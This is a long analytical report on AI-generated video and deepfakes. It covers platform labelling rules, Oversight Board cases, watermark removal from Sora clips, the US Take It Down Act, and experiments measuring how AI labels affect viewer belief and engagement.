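On the same day, the Board ruled on a fake video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland appeared to say that refugees were welcome even if they committed rape. She reported the video herself and appealed when Meta left it up, but no human reviewed the report or the appeal. Meta defended its decision once the Board took up the case, according to *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026). It said the video accused only some refugees, and did not need an AI label because it seemed intended as comedy and so was unlikely to deceive the public.

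In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), a majority of the Oversight Board found that a fake video of a councillor had to come down because it was hate speech against refugees. She had no claim under the bullying rules because she was a public figure. Most members would not have removed the video as misinformation, but would have given it a "High Risk AI" label. One minority considered that label too restrictive and preferred "AI info", while another favoured removal, partly because Meta applies so few AI labels.

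Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, reported that the Board made nine recommendations across the two September cases. In the councillor's case, the Board stressed its recommendation of heavier penalties for accounts that repeatedly share harmful deepfakes.

In four cases the Board ruled on in 2026 (Haifa, the woman on Instagram, the campaigner and the councillor), no human reviewer at Meta had acted on users' reports before the Board intervened. The Board selects cases that expose problems, so these four aren't evidence of how often reports go unread. But they do show that the last stage of appeal is slow, since the Instagram video and the councillor's video each stayed up for at least nine months.

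### Finding copies on YouTube

People can't report videos they don't know about. YouTube's likeness detection lets people upload photos of themselves, search for deepfakes that use their image and ask YouTube to delete any they find, according to EMARKETER's *YouTube’s automatic AI labels test creator, advertiser trust*. YouTube has also developed a tool that detects synthetic singing voices. Its partners can use the tool through Content ID, YouTube's system for matching copyrighted material.

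A match doesn't guarantee removal. Under its privacy guidelines, YouTube considers whether the video is realistic, whether it identifies the person and whether it is parody or has other public interest value. It might therefore remove a convincing fake of the councillor but leave up a crude sketch of her. YouTube also considers whether the uploader disclosed the use of AI, but it can still remove a labelled video after a privacy complaint.

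The Oversight Board considered a similar system for Meta in the Instagram case and decided against recommending it. Such tools mostly rely on facial recognition, which raises concerns about privacy, surveillance and bias. People must also give the platform a record of their face before it can protect them. That may be easy for a performer whose face already appears in thousands of videos, but harder for someone who has closed her account to escape an abuser.

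### The US Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against platforms that don't comply. The UK also has a 48-hour limit, and India requires removal of non-consensual sexual content within 24 hours of a complaint.

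Under the US Act, a victim can authorize someone else to make the request, so a friend could act for a person who had left the platform. But the Act defines intimate imagery narrowly, as showing sexually explicit conduct or uncovered intimate parts of the body. The Instagram video would probably fall outside the Act because it showed a clothed woman whose underwear was briefly visible. The videos of the campaigner and the councillor would certainly fall outside it.

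In the EU, a person depicted in a video can notify the platform that it is illegal, for instance because it breaches national privacy or defamation law. If the platform refuses to remove the video, that person can use the same complaint and settlement procedures as an uploader whose video has been taken down. These procedures cover more kinds of fake than the US Act does, but they have no 48-hour deadline.

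The Take It Down Act's 48-hour limit gives platforms little time to check whether a removal request is honest. The Act protects platforms from liability for removing lawful material in good faith, and doesn't require them to hear from the uploader. If a platform removes a consensual or non-intimate video after a false request, the creator has to rely on whatever appeal the platform chooses to offer.

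## Undisclosed AI video and removed watermarks

An AI video reaches viewers without a label when its uploader doesn't declare it and the platform finds no signal it can act on. Some uploaders don't declare their videos because they want to deceive viewers. Others worry that a label will reduce their likes, want to deliver clean footage to a client, or don't know that the rule covers their clip. Some also remove the toolmaker's visible watermark before posting.

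### Why uploaders stay silent

People who want to deceive have the clearest motive to hide their use of AI. Disclosing it would have defeated the purpose of the page that posted fake ruins in Haifa as live news. Rachel Tobac, head of the security company SocialProof Security, supplied other examples without watermarks for 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web*. In one, a child begs their parents for bail money. In another, a woman tells the local news that she couldn't vote because her polling place had shut.

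Harmless clips can also earn more when viewers think they are real. Tobac pointed to a video of a woman on the subway proposing to a stranger, who accepts. One copy without a watermark had almost 5 million likes on TikTok, and many commenters thought it was real. She expected accounts that post such clips to collect as much creator money as they could before platforms learned to detect them.

Professional users often just want video without a visible watermark, like the paying customers who complained on OpenAI's forum. In one thread, *SORA : Why Watermarks Devalue AI Products and Should Be Removed*, a customer recommended invisible watermarks instead. These users object to the logo but might be willing to declare AI use when they upload.

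There is only indirect evidence that some uploaders don't know the rules, but the rules are easy to get wrong. YouTube requires a travel promoter to declare AI footage of a surfer in Maui, yet lets a creator use a beauty filter without disclosing it. Disclosure is also awkward on some platforms, as Gao and colleagues found that only eight of the 14 with disclosure rules gave creators a labelling system. Uploaders on the other six had to find their own way to comply.

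### What a label costs in engagement

Some evidence supports creators' fear that a label will reduce their likes. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) examined audience responses to TikTok posts before and after the platform made disclosure mandatory. The *Journal of Consumer Research* published the finished study in 2026. It covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, a summary for marketers by Science Says. Posts with a disclosure received 7% to 8% fewer likes and about 7% less engagement overall.

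Creators choose what to make with AI, so the TikTok data can't fully separate the effect of a label from other differences between posts. Carney and colleagues therefore also ran eight preregistered experiments and again found that disclosure reduced engagement.

The drop reflected a weaker parasocial connection, the one-sided emotional bond that people form with a creator, rather than doubts about quality or a general aversion to AI. Participants felt less connected partly because they thought the creator had made less effort. Science Says reports that perceived effort fell by 15.6% and connection by 14.5%. The effect disappeared when the disclosure named a tool that seemed to take skill, such as Photoshop's Neural Filters, so creators who explain the work behind a clip might see a smaller drop. The study mixed video with still images, so it gives no separate figure for video.

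Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026), in *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, found much larger effects. They ran two online experiments, with 325 and 371 participants, and published them in the journal *Electronic Markets*. Participants viewed Instagram profiles with visual content labelled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. The content was identical, so only the label could explain a difference. Sørensen, in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, an article from the researchers' business school, gives the approximate falls in emotional engagement compared with the "human-created" label:

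| Content | AI-enhanced | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional, such as an influencer's sunset | 24 percentage points | 46 percentage points |
| Rational, such as a product explanation | 13 percentage points | 27 percentage points |

Showing the label only after people had seen the content reduced the penalty for AI-enhanced emotional posts by about 13 points, but made no difference for fully AI-generated ones. EU law would rule out this approach for deepfakes because it requires disclosure no later than when viewers first see the clip.

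These percentages aren't comparable with the 7% to 8% from TikTok, because they are based on how people said they felt, while the TikTok figure is based on likes. The experiments also compared AI labels with an explicit "human-created" label, whereas an ordinary post has no label. People scrolling a real feed may also overlook a small notice. The TikTok study is therefore the better guide to what a creator would lose, while the experiments better show which kinds of content are hurt most.

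Several other studies found no penalty, including the 911-participant experiment on label designs. Tubefilter's *TikTok's AI labels might not be effective* (2026) cites another experiment in which plain AI labels had little effect on whether people said they would engage with a post. On TikTok, Stanusch and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI content. But they had only 161 AI videos on one of their two dates, and likes vary so much between videos that a 7% drop could easily go undetected in a sample this small.

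The wording of a label may matter more than its length. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) tested three levels of detail on AI images with 105 participants. More detailed labels seemed more transparent but did not change engagement. In two experiments with 760 participants on simulated feeds, Gong, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that people avoided content more when its label was ambiguous than when it had a clear label or none. This gives creators reason to worry about vague notices such as "AI info".

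Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI*, however, describes a study of short-form video in which disclosure increased engagement but lowered viewers' opinion of the quality. Overall, disclosure seems likely to modestly reduce likes for creators whose followers feel attached to them. The evidence for such a loss is much weaker when, for example, a museum uses AI video to show how a bridge collapsed.

### Whether platforms penalize disclosure

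According to GearBriefly (2026), a site for creators, YouTube says its AI label doesn't reduce reach or earnings, and TikTok says on its support page that its label doesn't reduce distribution as long as the video follows its other rules.

These assurances can be true even if labelled videos reach fewer people. Platforms rank videos partly by how viewers respond, and *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) notes that they allocate rewards through measures such as watch time, clicks and shares. If viewers respond less warmly to a labelled clip, the ranking system may show it to fewer people without using the label. TikTok's planned control for seeing less AI content would reduce reach more directly.

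A creator's incentive to hide AI use also depends on the risk of getting caught. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models this choice, assuming that viewers value a video of quality v at only fv once they know AI made it, where f is between 0 and 1. If the platform exposes a creator who hid AI use, viewers discount the video further for the concealment, to fkv, where k is also below 1.

A simplified version of the model shows how these quantities interact. If the platform catches an undisclosed video with probability q, hiding AI use is worth (1 − q)v + qfkv on average, while disclosing it is worth fv. Hiding therefore pays when

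q < (1 − f) / (1 − fk)

Suppose a label reduces a video's value by 7% (f = 0.93), roughly in line with the TikTok study, and exposure reduces what remains by a further 20% (k = 0.8). Creators then gain from hiding their use of AI only if the platform catches fewer than 27% of undisclosed videos. But in the model, f is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the average discount is 50%. At f = 0.5, the platform would have to catch 83% to remove the incentive to hide.

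Actual detection rates may be too low even for the milder case. In the feed sample by Rijsbosch and colleagues, only 14 of 43 deepfakes on risky topics carried any platform label, including labels added by creators. So platforms caught at most a third of the undeclared deepfakes.

A label that viewers notice is likely to reduce engagement more, which, under the formula, strengthens the reason to hide AI use unless detection also improves. Platforms have a stake too, because they depend on engagement. Michael Wessel, one of the researchers behind the Instagram experiments, told Sørensen that many platforms deliberately make AI labels easy to overlook, so that they can meet transparency requirements while users are unlikely to notice the labels.

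### Political video in the 2026 US midterms

Political advertisers often did not disclose their use of AI in the campaign for the November 2026 US midterm elections. By October 11, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% did not disclose it, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). Some used AI in place of stock footage, while others were deepfakes, such as one of a Texas Senate candidate delivering a fabricated monologue.

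The 70% figure counts an invented shot of a factory the same as an invented speech, although the speech matters far more to voters, so it is not a rate of deception. The true share of undisclosed AI videos could also be higher, because researchers can more easily find AI videos that carry a disclosure.

Fear of losing likes is probably a weaker motive for political campaigns than for influencers, since campaigns can pay to reach their audience. But political advertising often relies on emotion, and Seeger and colleagues found the largest penalties for emotional content. A campaign may also worry that an AI label would make viewers doubt its message.

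### How Sora's visible watermark became optional

Within about a week of Sora 2's launch on September 30, 2025, half a dozen websites offered to remove its visible watermark. 404 Media tested three, and each removed the logo within seconds. Later that month, Rubinson and Chomnalez found that a free service removed the logo in about four minutes and left slight blurring in its place.

Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies manipulated images, told 404 Media that this was "predictable", because similar services had appeared within hours of earlier models' release. Neither he nor Tobac considered it a reason to give up on watermarks, which Tobac called "the bare minimum". When people repost a clip without removing its logo, viewers can still tell that it is AI-generated.

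OpenAI also supplied some videos without the logo. At launch it promised a visible watermark on "all outputs", but by March 2026 it promised one only on "many outputs". The system card published on launch day already limited the promise to videos downloaded from the Sora website or app, which excluded the API.

OpenAI removed the watermark from some Sora downloads less than two weeks after launch. Roboin Blog's *OpenAI removes watermarks from Sora-generated videos* (2025) reported that around October 11, ChatGPT Pro subscribers could download videos without the watermark if they were made from text prompts, including videos they had made earlier. OpenAI had not announced the change at the time.

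| Source of the video | Visible watermark |
|---|---|
| App or website, without a Pro plan | Yes |
| Pro plan, from a text prompt | No, from about October 11, 2025 |
| Pro plan, from an image | Yes, as of October 2025 |
| Photograph of a real person (March 2026 rule) | Yes, once shared |
| API | No |

A Pro plan cost $200 a month, which would deter a casual prankster but probably not a political campaign or a profitable scam. Other companies also sold video without visible watermarks. In June 2026, ClipJury, a site that compares AI tools, listed a visible watermark on every plan for Google's Veo except the most expensive, which cost about $100 a month. It also listed watermarks on free exports from Kling and Runway, whose paid plans started at about $10 and $12 a month, respectively.

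OpenAI also said that every Sora video contained C2PA metadata, but one user's tests cast doubt on this. *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports finding the metadata only in Pro downloads without the logo. The user tested only the Sora website on a Windows computer, and The Washington Post found the metadata in its own Sora clip that October, so OpenAI's practice may have varied. If the user was right, though, many Sora files had only one of the two marks that OpenAI had promised.

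An intact watermark did not always stop people from believing a video was real. Rubinson and Chomnalez identified three Sora videos that people cited as evidence of police detaining and pepper-spraying Antifa protesters. The clips still had the watermark, yet many users appeared to believe them, and they drew millions of views on X, Instagram and TikTok.

### AI marks on genuine footage

Someone who wants to discredit a real video can add an AI watermark to it. Roboin Blog reported in October 2025 that tools for putting Sora's logo on ordinary footage were available, and warned that people could use them to pass off genuine videos as fakes. It gave no example of anyone doing so, and well-documented cases of deliberate misuse are hard to find.

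Most documented cases of AI marks on genuine images are accidental. In 2024, for example, Instagram put a "Made with AI" label on a photograph by Pete Souza, with no intent to discredit him.

A deliberate false mark would be harder to correct. If a bystander films a police officer hitting a demonstrator and somebody reposts the clip with a Sora logo, the bystander can't remove the logo from the repost. YouTube's setting for correcting an AI label works only on a creator's own uploads. The original file, or a copy posted before Sora existed, would be good evidence that the footage is real. A search with OpenAI's internal tools that finds no match might also help, if those tools still run.

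### What each countermeasure misses

Combining a visible logo with hidden marks is the most direct answer to watermark removal, because a platform may still be able to read the hidden marks after someone removes the logo. This would catch many casual reposts, but not video from models that add no marks. Farid expected somebody to release a model comparable to OpenAI's soon, without its safeguards.

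Penalties such as those on YouTube and X change the incentive to leave AI video undisclosed. In August 2026, Instagram went further by tying reach to disclosure. Profiles that feature an AI-generated person must add an "AI-generated profile" label or lose their place in recommendations, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*. Net Influencer reported that profiles that add the label themselves keep their normal distribution, and that those dropped from recommendations can return by adding it.

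These profiles now risk losing reach if they don't disclose that they are AI, which could easily outweigh a 7% loss of likes. But the rule covers accounts run by invented people, so creators who appear as themselves and post an occasional AI clip don't need the profile label. Penalties also work only if the platform recognizes undisclosed AI, and they do little to deter a scammer with a disposable account or a campaign that pays for its audience.

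Lawmakers can also target the removal services. China's labelling rules bar anyone from supplying tools or services for maliciously removing AI labels. Elsewhere, the maker of a video generator may have only its contract with its users to rely on. ClipJury notes that removing Sora's watermark broke OpenAI's terms, but those terms don't bind a website that never agreed to them. A legal ban could push the best-known services out of search results and app stores, but it would be much harder to enforce against services abroad or software people run on their own computers. It would also have to exempt ordinary editing programs, which have many legitimate uses.

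The remaining option is to label authentic footage instead. A camera can sign a recording when it is made, and a platform can then tell viewers that the video came from a camera. YouTube's "How this content was made" panel can already describe a video's origin, as well as any meaningful alteration. People who post fakes want to remove AI marks, but a reporter who films a flood will try to preserve a mark showing that the footage came from a camera.

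Accepting only signed video would exclude most existing genuine video. The museum's archive film predates signed recording, and many witnesses will keep filming on phones that don't support it. Editing or uploading can break the signature, and some witnesses have good reason to avoid any record that might identify them. A camera can also sign a staged scene, or footage that somebody later reposts with a false caption.

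## Testing whether labels change what viewers believe

An AI label can work in one respect and fail in another. Suppose Meta had put its "High Risk AI" label on the fake video of ruined buildings in Haifa. Some viewers would have scrolled past without noticing it. Others might have read the label and still thought the footage looked real, or accepted that AI made the video but still been left thinking that Haifa was in ruins. People who didn't believe the video could have shared it anyway.

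Researchers have measured whether people notice a label, judge the content to be AI-made, believe its claim and act on it. A clear warning makes people much more likely to think a video is fake. It has less effect on what they believe about the events in the video, and a plain "AI-generated" label hardly affects what they say they would share. Much of this evidence comes from still images or text, so it may not apply to video.

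### Noticing and remembering a label

In 2025 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, found that 85% of adults supported AI labels on online platforms but only 34% recalled ever seeing one. Large platforms had been adding labels for more than a year by then, so some of the other 66% had probably had one on their screens without noticing it.

Some people miss labels even when researchers pay them to look at a post. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed each participant a single post with a small banner under its image. Some participants said afterwards that they had not noticed the banner at first.

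People who do read a label can remember it well, at least for a short time. Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, showed 204 people about 50 short videos of then US president Joe Biden, each with the text "actual video" or "Deepfake" underneath. Participants then tried to recall which kind of video each of a list of statements had come from. They correctly identified 93.8% of the deepfakes and 84.2% of the real videos.

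Every video in that experiment had a label, so there was no unlabelled group to show how much the labels helped. Some of the fake statements were outlandish, such as a wish to give the White House a more politically correct name, so participants could have guessed they were fake without remembering any label. The participants were also young, with an average age under 22. More importantly, someone can remember that a video was fake and still let it affect their opinion of the person in it.

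### A fake confession, with and without a warning

Continued influence is a video's effect on viewers' judgement after they have been told it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested for it in three video experiments, reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*.

The first two experiments, with participants in the United States, used a 60-second video that appears to have been filmed secretly in a bar. In it, a fictional local government official called John Carter admits taking a bribe. The researchers made three versions. One was an unedited recording of an actor. In the deepfake, software replaced that actor's face with another person's. The control version showed much the same scene, but the noise of a slot machine drowned out the confession.

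Before watching the video, some participants read a specific warning that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read a generic warning to be "aware of the existence of deepfake videos". Both warnings came with a short explanation of what a deepfake is.

Afterwards, participants rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime on a scale from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"). Zero meant "impossible to say", which is the sensible answer for someone with no evidence. They used the same scale to rate whether the video was a deepfake.

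Experiment 1 had 175 participants in two conditions. The 75 people who saw the deepfake after a specific warning gave an average guilt rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 among the 100 who saw the control video. Warned viewers also considered Carter less suitable for public office. But nobody saw the deepfake without a warning, so the experiment could not show how much the warning had helped.

Experiment 2 filled that gap. It had 275 participants, of whom 116 saw the genuine recording and the rest saw one of these:

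| What participants saw | People | "Carter is guilty" | "The video is a deepfake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 37 | 2.14 | 0.27 |
| Deepfake, generic warning | 40 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 34 | 0.62 | 1.88 |
| Control video | 48 | −0.29 | 0.00 |

Without a warning, the deepfake was as damaging as the genuine recording, which scored 2.18. The deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points over the control video, but by only 0.91 points after the specific warning. The warning therefore removed about 63% of the deepfake's influence, though this figure is rough because the groups were small. The remaining influence was 0.60 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 1.05.

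The generic warning lowered the guilt rating by 1.41 points without making people more convinced that the video was a deepfake. The specific warning convinced many more people that the video was fake but hardly lowered the guilt rating any further. A warning can apparently make people more cautious about a video without persuading them that AI made it. People were also more cautious about the genuine recording, which is why Clark and Lewandowsky advise against generic warnings.

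Experiment 3, with 223 participants in the UK, used a different story and technology from the earlier experiments. Generative AI produced a two-minute video of Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer, confessing to her followers that she had eaten meat. The tool had learned the actor's appearance from a single three-minute recording of her telling an unrelated story. Participants rated whether they believed someone had seen Palmer eating a burger.

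| What participants saw | People | Believed the confession because of the video |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 56 | 87.5% |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 50 | 56.0% |
| Genuine video, no warning | 60 | 83.3% |

On the seven-point scale, people who saw the deepfake after a warning averaged 1.04, compared with 2.00 for those who saw the genuine video without a warning. This experiment had no control video, so it can't show what participants would have believed about Palmer without hearing her confess. Still, a much newer kind of deepfake, about a far less serious matter, produced a similar pattern.

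### Viewers who accepted the warning

The video still influenced people who believed the warning. In Experiment 1, 52 of the 75 warned participants agreed that the video was a deepfake, and their average guilt rating was also 0.87. Of these 52 people, 28 explained their verdict by pointing to what Carter said or did in the video.

The later experiments gave similar results:

| Experiment | People who judged the deepfake fake after a warning | Average guilt rating | Relied on the video to conclude guilt |
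|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 0.87 | 54% |
| 2 | 47 | 0.43 | 45% |
| 3 | 30 | 0.67 | 50% |

These figures are less reliable than the main comparisons. The researchers assigned the warnings at random, but participants decided whether to accept them, and those who did may have differed from the rest. People who answered only "maybe yes" also appear to count as accepting the warning, although they might reasonably have given the confession some weight. In Experiment 2, the group includes 19 people who had read only the generic warning, which did not identify this video as fake.

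Clark and Lewandowsky's main caveat is what they call "nested fiction". Participants had to judge a fictional man using a video that was fake even within his story. Some may have treated the confession as a fact about Carter within the story, much as a cinema audience considers a character guilty while knowing that the film is invented. The researchers cannot rule out that this explains part of the result. They found no sign of such confusion in participants' written explanations, but people who misunderstood the task might not have realized it.

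Another question in Experiment 1, which asked whether the video showed "what actually happened", shows how easily this can happen. Some people answered about the noise that covered Carter's words, and others objected that the video showed a man describing an event, not the event itself. The researchers had wanted to know whether people thought someone had manipulated the video, and they disregarded the answers.

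In Experiment 3, only 6 of the 30 people who accepted that the deepfake was fake mentioned the warning as a reason, while 24 mentioned something in the video, such as a visual flaw. Clark and Lewandowsky suspect that people didn't trust the warning. The warning may instead have prompted people to look for flaws, which they then reported. Either way, as video generators improve, viewers will find fewer flaws that confirm a label.

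### A fake witness

A follow-up with much larger groups also found that a warning only partly worked. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, including Clark and Lewandowsky, ran two video experiments with 1,250 UK participants each for *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026).

Participants first read a 399-word briefing about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most then watched an AI-generated woman tell a podcast that she had seen the driver, a local politician called Christian Whittaker. For some, a warning appeared for at least five seconds before the video. This warning was stronger than the one in the earlier experiments because it included the words "the content is likely to be false". A control group read only the briefing.

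In both experiments, the warning made people less inclined to blame Whittaker, but they still blamed him more than the control group did. Since everyone had read the same briefing, this difference must come from the video. The researchers also asked about other subjects, such as how well the police had handled the case, to make the study's purpose less obvious.

Spearing and colleagues tested whether a warning would work better if viewers had another reason to doubt the witness. In the first experiment they varied her accent, expecting people in the UK to find her less credible with an Indian accent than with a British one. But participants who heard the Indian accent were more inclined to blame Whittaker and less likely to think the video was fake. The researchers suggest that people may notice flaws in synthetic speech more easily in a familiar accent.

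In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The warning reduced belief in both versions, but by more when the witness was a doctor. Viewers already gave less weight to the accusation from the convicted fraudster, so there may have been less belief for the warning to reduce. Even with both the warning and the unflattering introduction, the video still had about half the effect of the version with the doctor and no warning.

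One explanation is that people want a complete account of an event. If they dismiss the accusation against Whittaker, they no longer know who drove the car, so they keep blaming the only person named. On this theory, a label would work better if it also included what really happened. A platform could sometimes add this for a fake news report with help from fact-checkers, but it couldn't get the information from a watermark that shows only that AI made the video.

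The larger samples make it unlikely that the continued influence is due to chance, but the problem of nested fiction remains. Whittaker doesn't exist, so there is no true answer to whether he caused the accident, and viewers knew nothing else about him that they could compare with the video.

### Damage to real politicians

Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues also used videos, featuring real politicians, in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). They surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times over about a week in 2021. Petrova (2026) describes the experiment and its results in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*.

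Participants watched either a genuine political address or a deepfake. The American deepfake made Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, seem to sympathize with the Capitol rioters. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme speech against immigration. Both statements were so out of character that participants found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine videos.

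Participants' opinions of Pelosi and Buma still fell, most of all among people who had liked them beforehand. Those who already disliked the politicians had little room to lower their ratings. The videos did not change broader political views, so Americans who watched the Pelosi deepfake did not become more sympathetic to the riot.

Some participants read a point-by-point fact-check straight after the video. The fact-check made them even less likely to believe the footage but did not repair the politician's reputation. General advice on spotting fake news, shown before the video, had almost no effect.

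Disliking a politician after watching a deepfake is different from believing its false claim. Someone may know that Pelosi never praised the rioters and still feel colder towards her after seeing a video in which she appears to. A label addresses the belief but may do little about the feeling. The fact-check also differed from an AI label because it came after the video and disputed the content instead of saying how the video was made.

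The damage had largely faded by the end of the week. That is reassuring for a single viewing, but an election campaign can release a video just before the vote or show it repeatedly. A second viewing increased the harm to Pelosi's reputation, although it didn't make the video more believable. The deepfakes had small visual glitches and used voice actors, so current tools could produce more convincing ones.

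### "AI-generated" or "misleading"

The warnings in these video experiments gave viewers more information than most platform labels do. They identified the video as a deepfake and included an explanation that such videos show things people never did. With a label reading "AI info", viewers have to work out whether the content is false. In two experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans, Wittenberg and colleagues used images to test how much the wording of labels matters.

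Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had called misleading. The researchers used 14 such images in Experiment 1 and 29 in Experiment 2. Participants first said how likely they were to share, like or comment on the post, or to look for more information. They then did an unrelated, distracting task before rating how much they believed the post's claim.

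Overall, labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations in Experiment 1 and by 0.25 in Experiment 2. These are modest changes. If belief ratings followed a bell curve, a drop of 0.25 standard deviations would move an average viewer from the 50th to about the 40th percentile of people who saw no label.

| Label | Change in belief, Experiment 1 | Change in belief, Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | −0.14 | −0.23 |
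| Manipulated | −0.27 | Not tested |
| False | −0.23 | Not tested |
| Altered | Not tested | −0.17 |
| Misleading | Not tested | −0.21 |
| Misleading and altered | Not tested | −0.28 |
| Misleading and AI-generated | Not tested | −0.34 |

The Experiment 2 figures for "AI-generated", "altered" and "misleading" on their own are calculated from averages in the paper. For example, adding "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.18 on average across labels with and without "misleading". The effect was 0.10 smaller when the label also said "misleading", so "AI-generated" alone must have lowered belief by about 0.18 plus half of 0.10, or 0.23.

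In Experiment 1, the process-based label "AI-generated" reduced belief about half as much as "manipulated", a label that suggests an intention to mislead. This difference was statistically significant, but the difference between "AI-generated" and "false" was not. In Experiment 2, "AI-generated" and the harm-based label "misleading" had nearly the same effect. The evidence that harm-based wording reduces belief more is therefore mixed. A label that combined both kinds of information had the largest estimated effect, which gives some support to wording such as Meta's "High Risk AI".

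The difference was clearer for engagement. In Experiment 1, "AI-generated" had no significant effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on a post, while the other three labels reduced sharing and liking. In Experiment 2, "AI-generated" again had no significant effect on engagement, but the other labels had little more effect. People share posts because they find them funny or relevant, so they may well share a post even if a label makes them believe it less. The fall in likes on TikTok described earlier doesn't contradict this result, because it comes from real accounts and from posts that were mostly not misinformation.

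Participants said that the "AI-generated" label helped them understand how the image was made more than the labels about accuracy did. But they also said that every label helped at least a little in judging whether the content was true. Many viewers evidently take a label about how content was made as a warning that it may be false.

This did no harm in the experiment because every image was misleading, but it would be a mistake with the museum's accurate clip of the bridge. Research on text suggests that accurate content can lose credibility in this way. Wittenberg and colleagues cite a study in which the label "AI-generated" made people doubt both true and false news headlines because they assumed that AI had made up the whole story. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, a 2025 study of text with a representative UK sample, found that labels lowered perceived accuracy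 but had limited broader effects.

### When knowing the source changes nothing

Labels can fail to change opinions even when nearly everybody believes them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this with text. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some read that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

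Of those told that AI wrote the message, 94.6% believed that it had. The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels did not significantly change that effect. The 95% interval for the difference between the AI label and no label ran from about −1.7 to +2.0 points, so the label could have removed only a small part of the persuasive effect. The AI label also did not change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

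That response can be reasonable for an argument, since the case for paying student athletes is as good or bad whoever wrote it. A video of a confession is different, because it is evidence only if the person really made the confession. Labels should therefore matter more for realistic video than for text. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, a specific warning removed much of the video's effect, but some remained, even though viewers who knew the confession was fake had no reason to give it any weight.

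Platforms can also label a claim itself as false. In Ofcom's *Helping Users to Assess Content Online* (2026), 6,000 UK adults judged 15 posts in a simulated feed. The posts were built around written claims, and five were false. Some participants saw each false post with a label saying that fact-checkers or an AI system had flagged it as fake, or with a note from other users casting doubt on it. Others took a short quiz on spotting false content before they saw the feed.

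The labels from fact-checkers and the AI system helped, but the quiz helped substantially more, even though it contained no information about the posts. The notes from other users, which resemble Community Notes on X, had no significant effect by themselves. The best combination was the quiz, a reminder and a fact-checker's label, which raised accuracy scores for the false posts by about 19%. Participants had to judge every post and earned a bonus for each correct answer, which gave them a reason to pay attention that people scrolling for fun don't have.

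### Showing viewers the whole record

Some researchers have tested whether viewers judge content better when they can see its full history. Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, built a mock Twitter (now X) feed. The 595 participants, from the US and the UK, each rated seven images and two videos. They then rated the same posts with an icon that opened a panel based on the C2PA standard. The panel showed who had signed the file, when, and what edits they had made.

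About half of the participants saw only normal records. The other half saw a mixture, in which some records were incomplete because of an unrecorded edit and others were invalid because someone had tampered with them. The table shows how belief in a post's claim changed on a five-point scale:

| Provenance record | Accurate posts | Misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, in a feed with only normal records | +0.02 | −0.35 |
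| Normal, in a mixed feed | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.45 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.24 | −0.57 |

Normal records helped people doubt misleading posts without reducing their belief in accurate ones. The records were most useful for composites, where the panel could show the original pictures. But when a record was invalid, participants treated that as a problem with the content, and their belief in accurate posts fell by more than a point.

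A platform that showed viewers every mismatch caused by ordinary re-encoding could make genuine footage look suspicious. This supports Young and colleagues' advice to show the public only high-confidence results.

Feng and colleagues tested three icon designs and four names, including "Content Credentials" and "Content History", and found no significant differences between them. Participants asked for clearer terms and for a way to judge credibility at a glance, which a full edit history can't easily provide.

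The study has several weaknesses as a guide to video. Every participant rated the posts first without provenance information and then with it. No group rated them twice without it, so some of the change in ratings may come from seeing the posts a second time. The main results combine videos and images, and most of the material was images. The study also predates platforms' use of credentials to label AI video, and its misleading posts were composites and wrongly captioned pictures rather than clips from a video generator.

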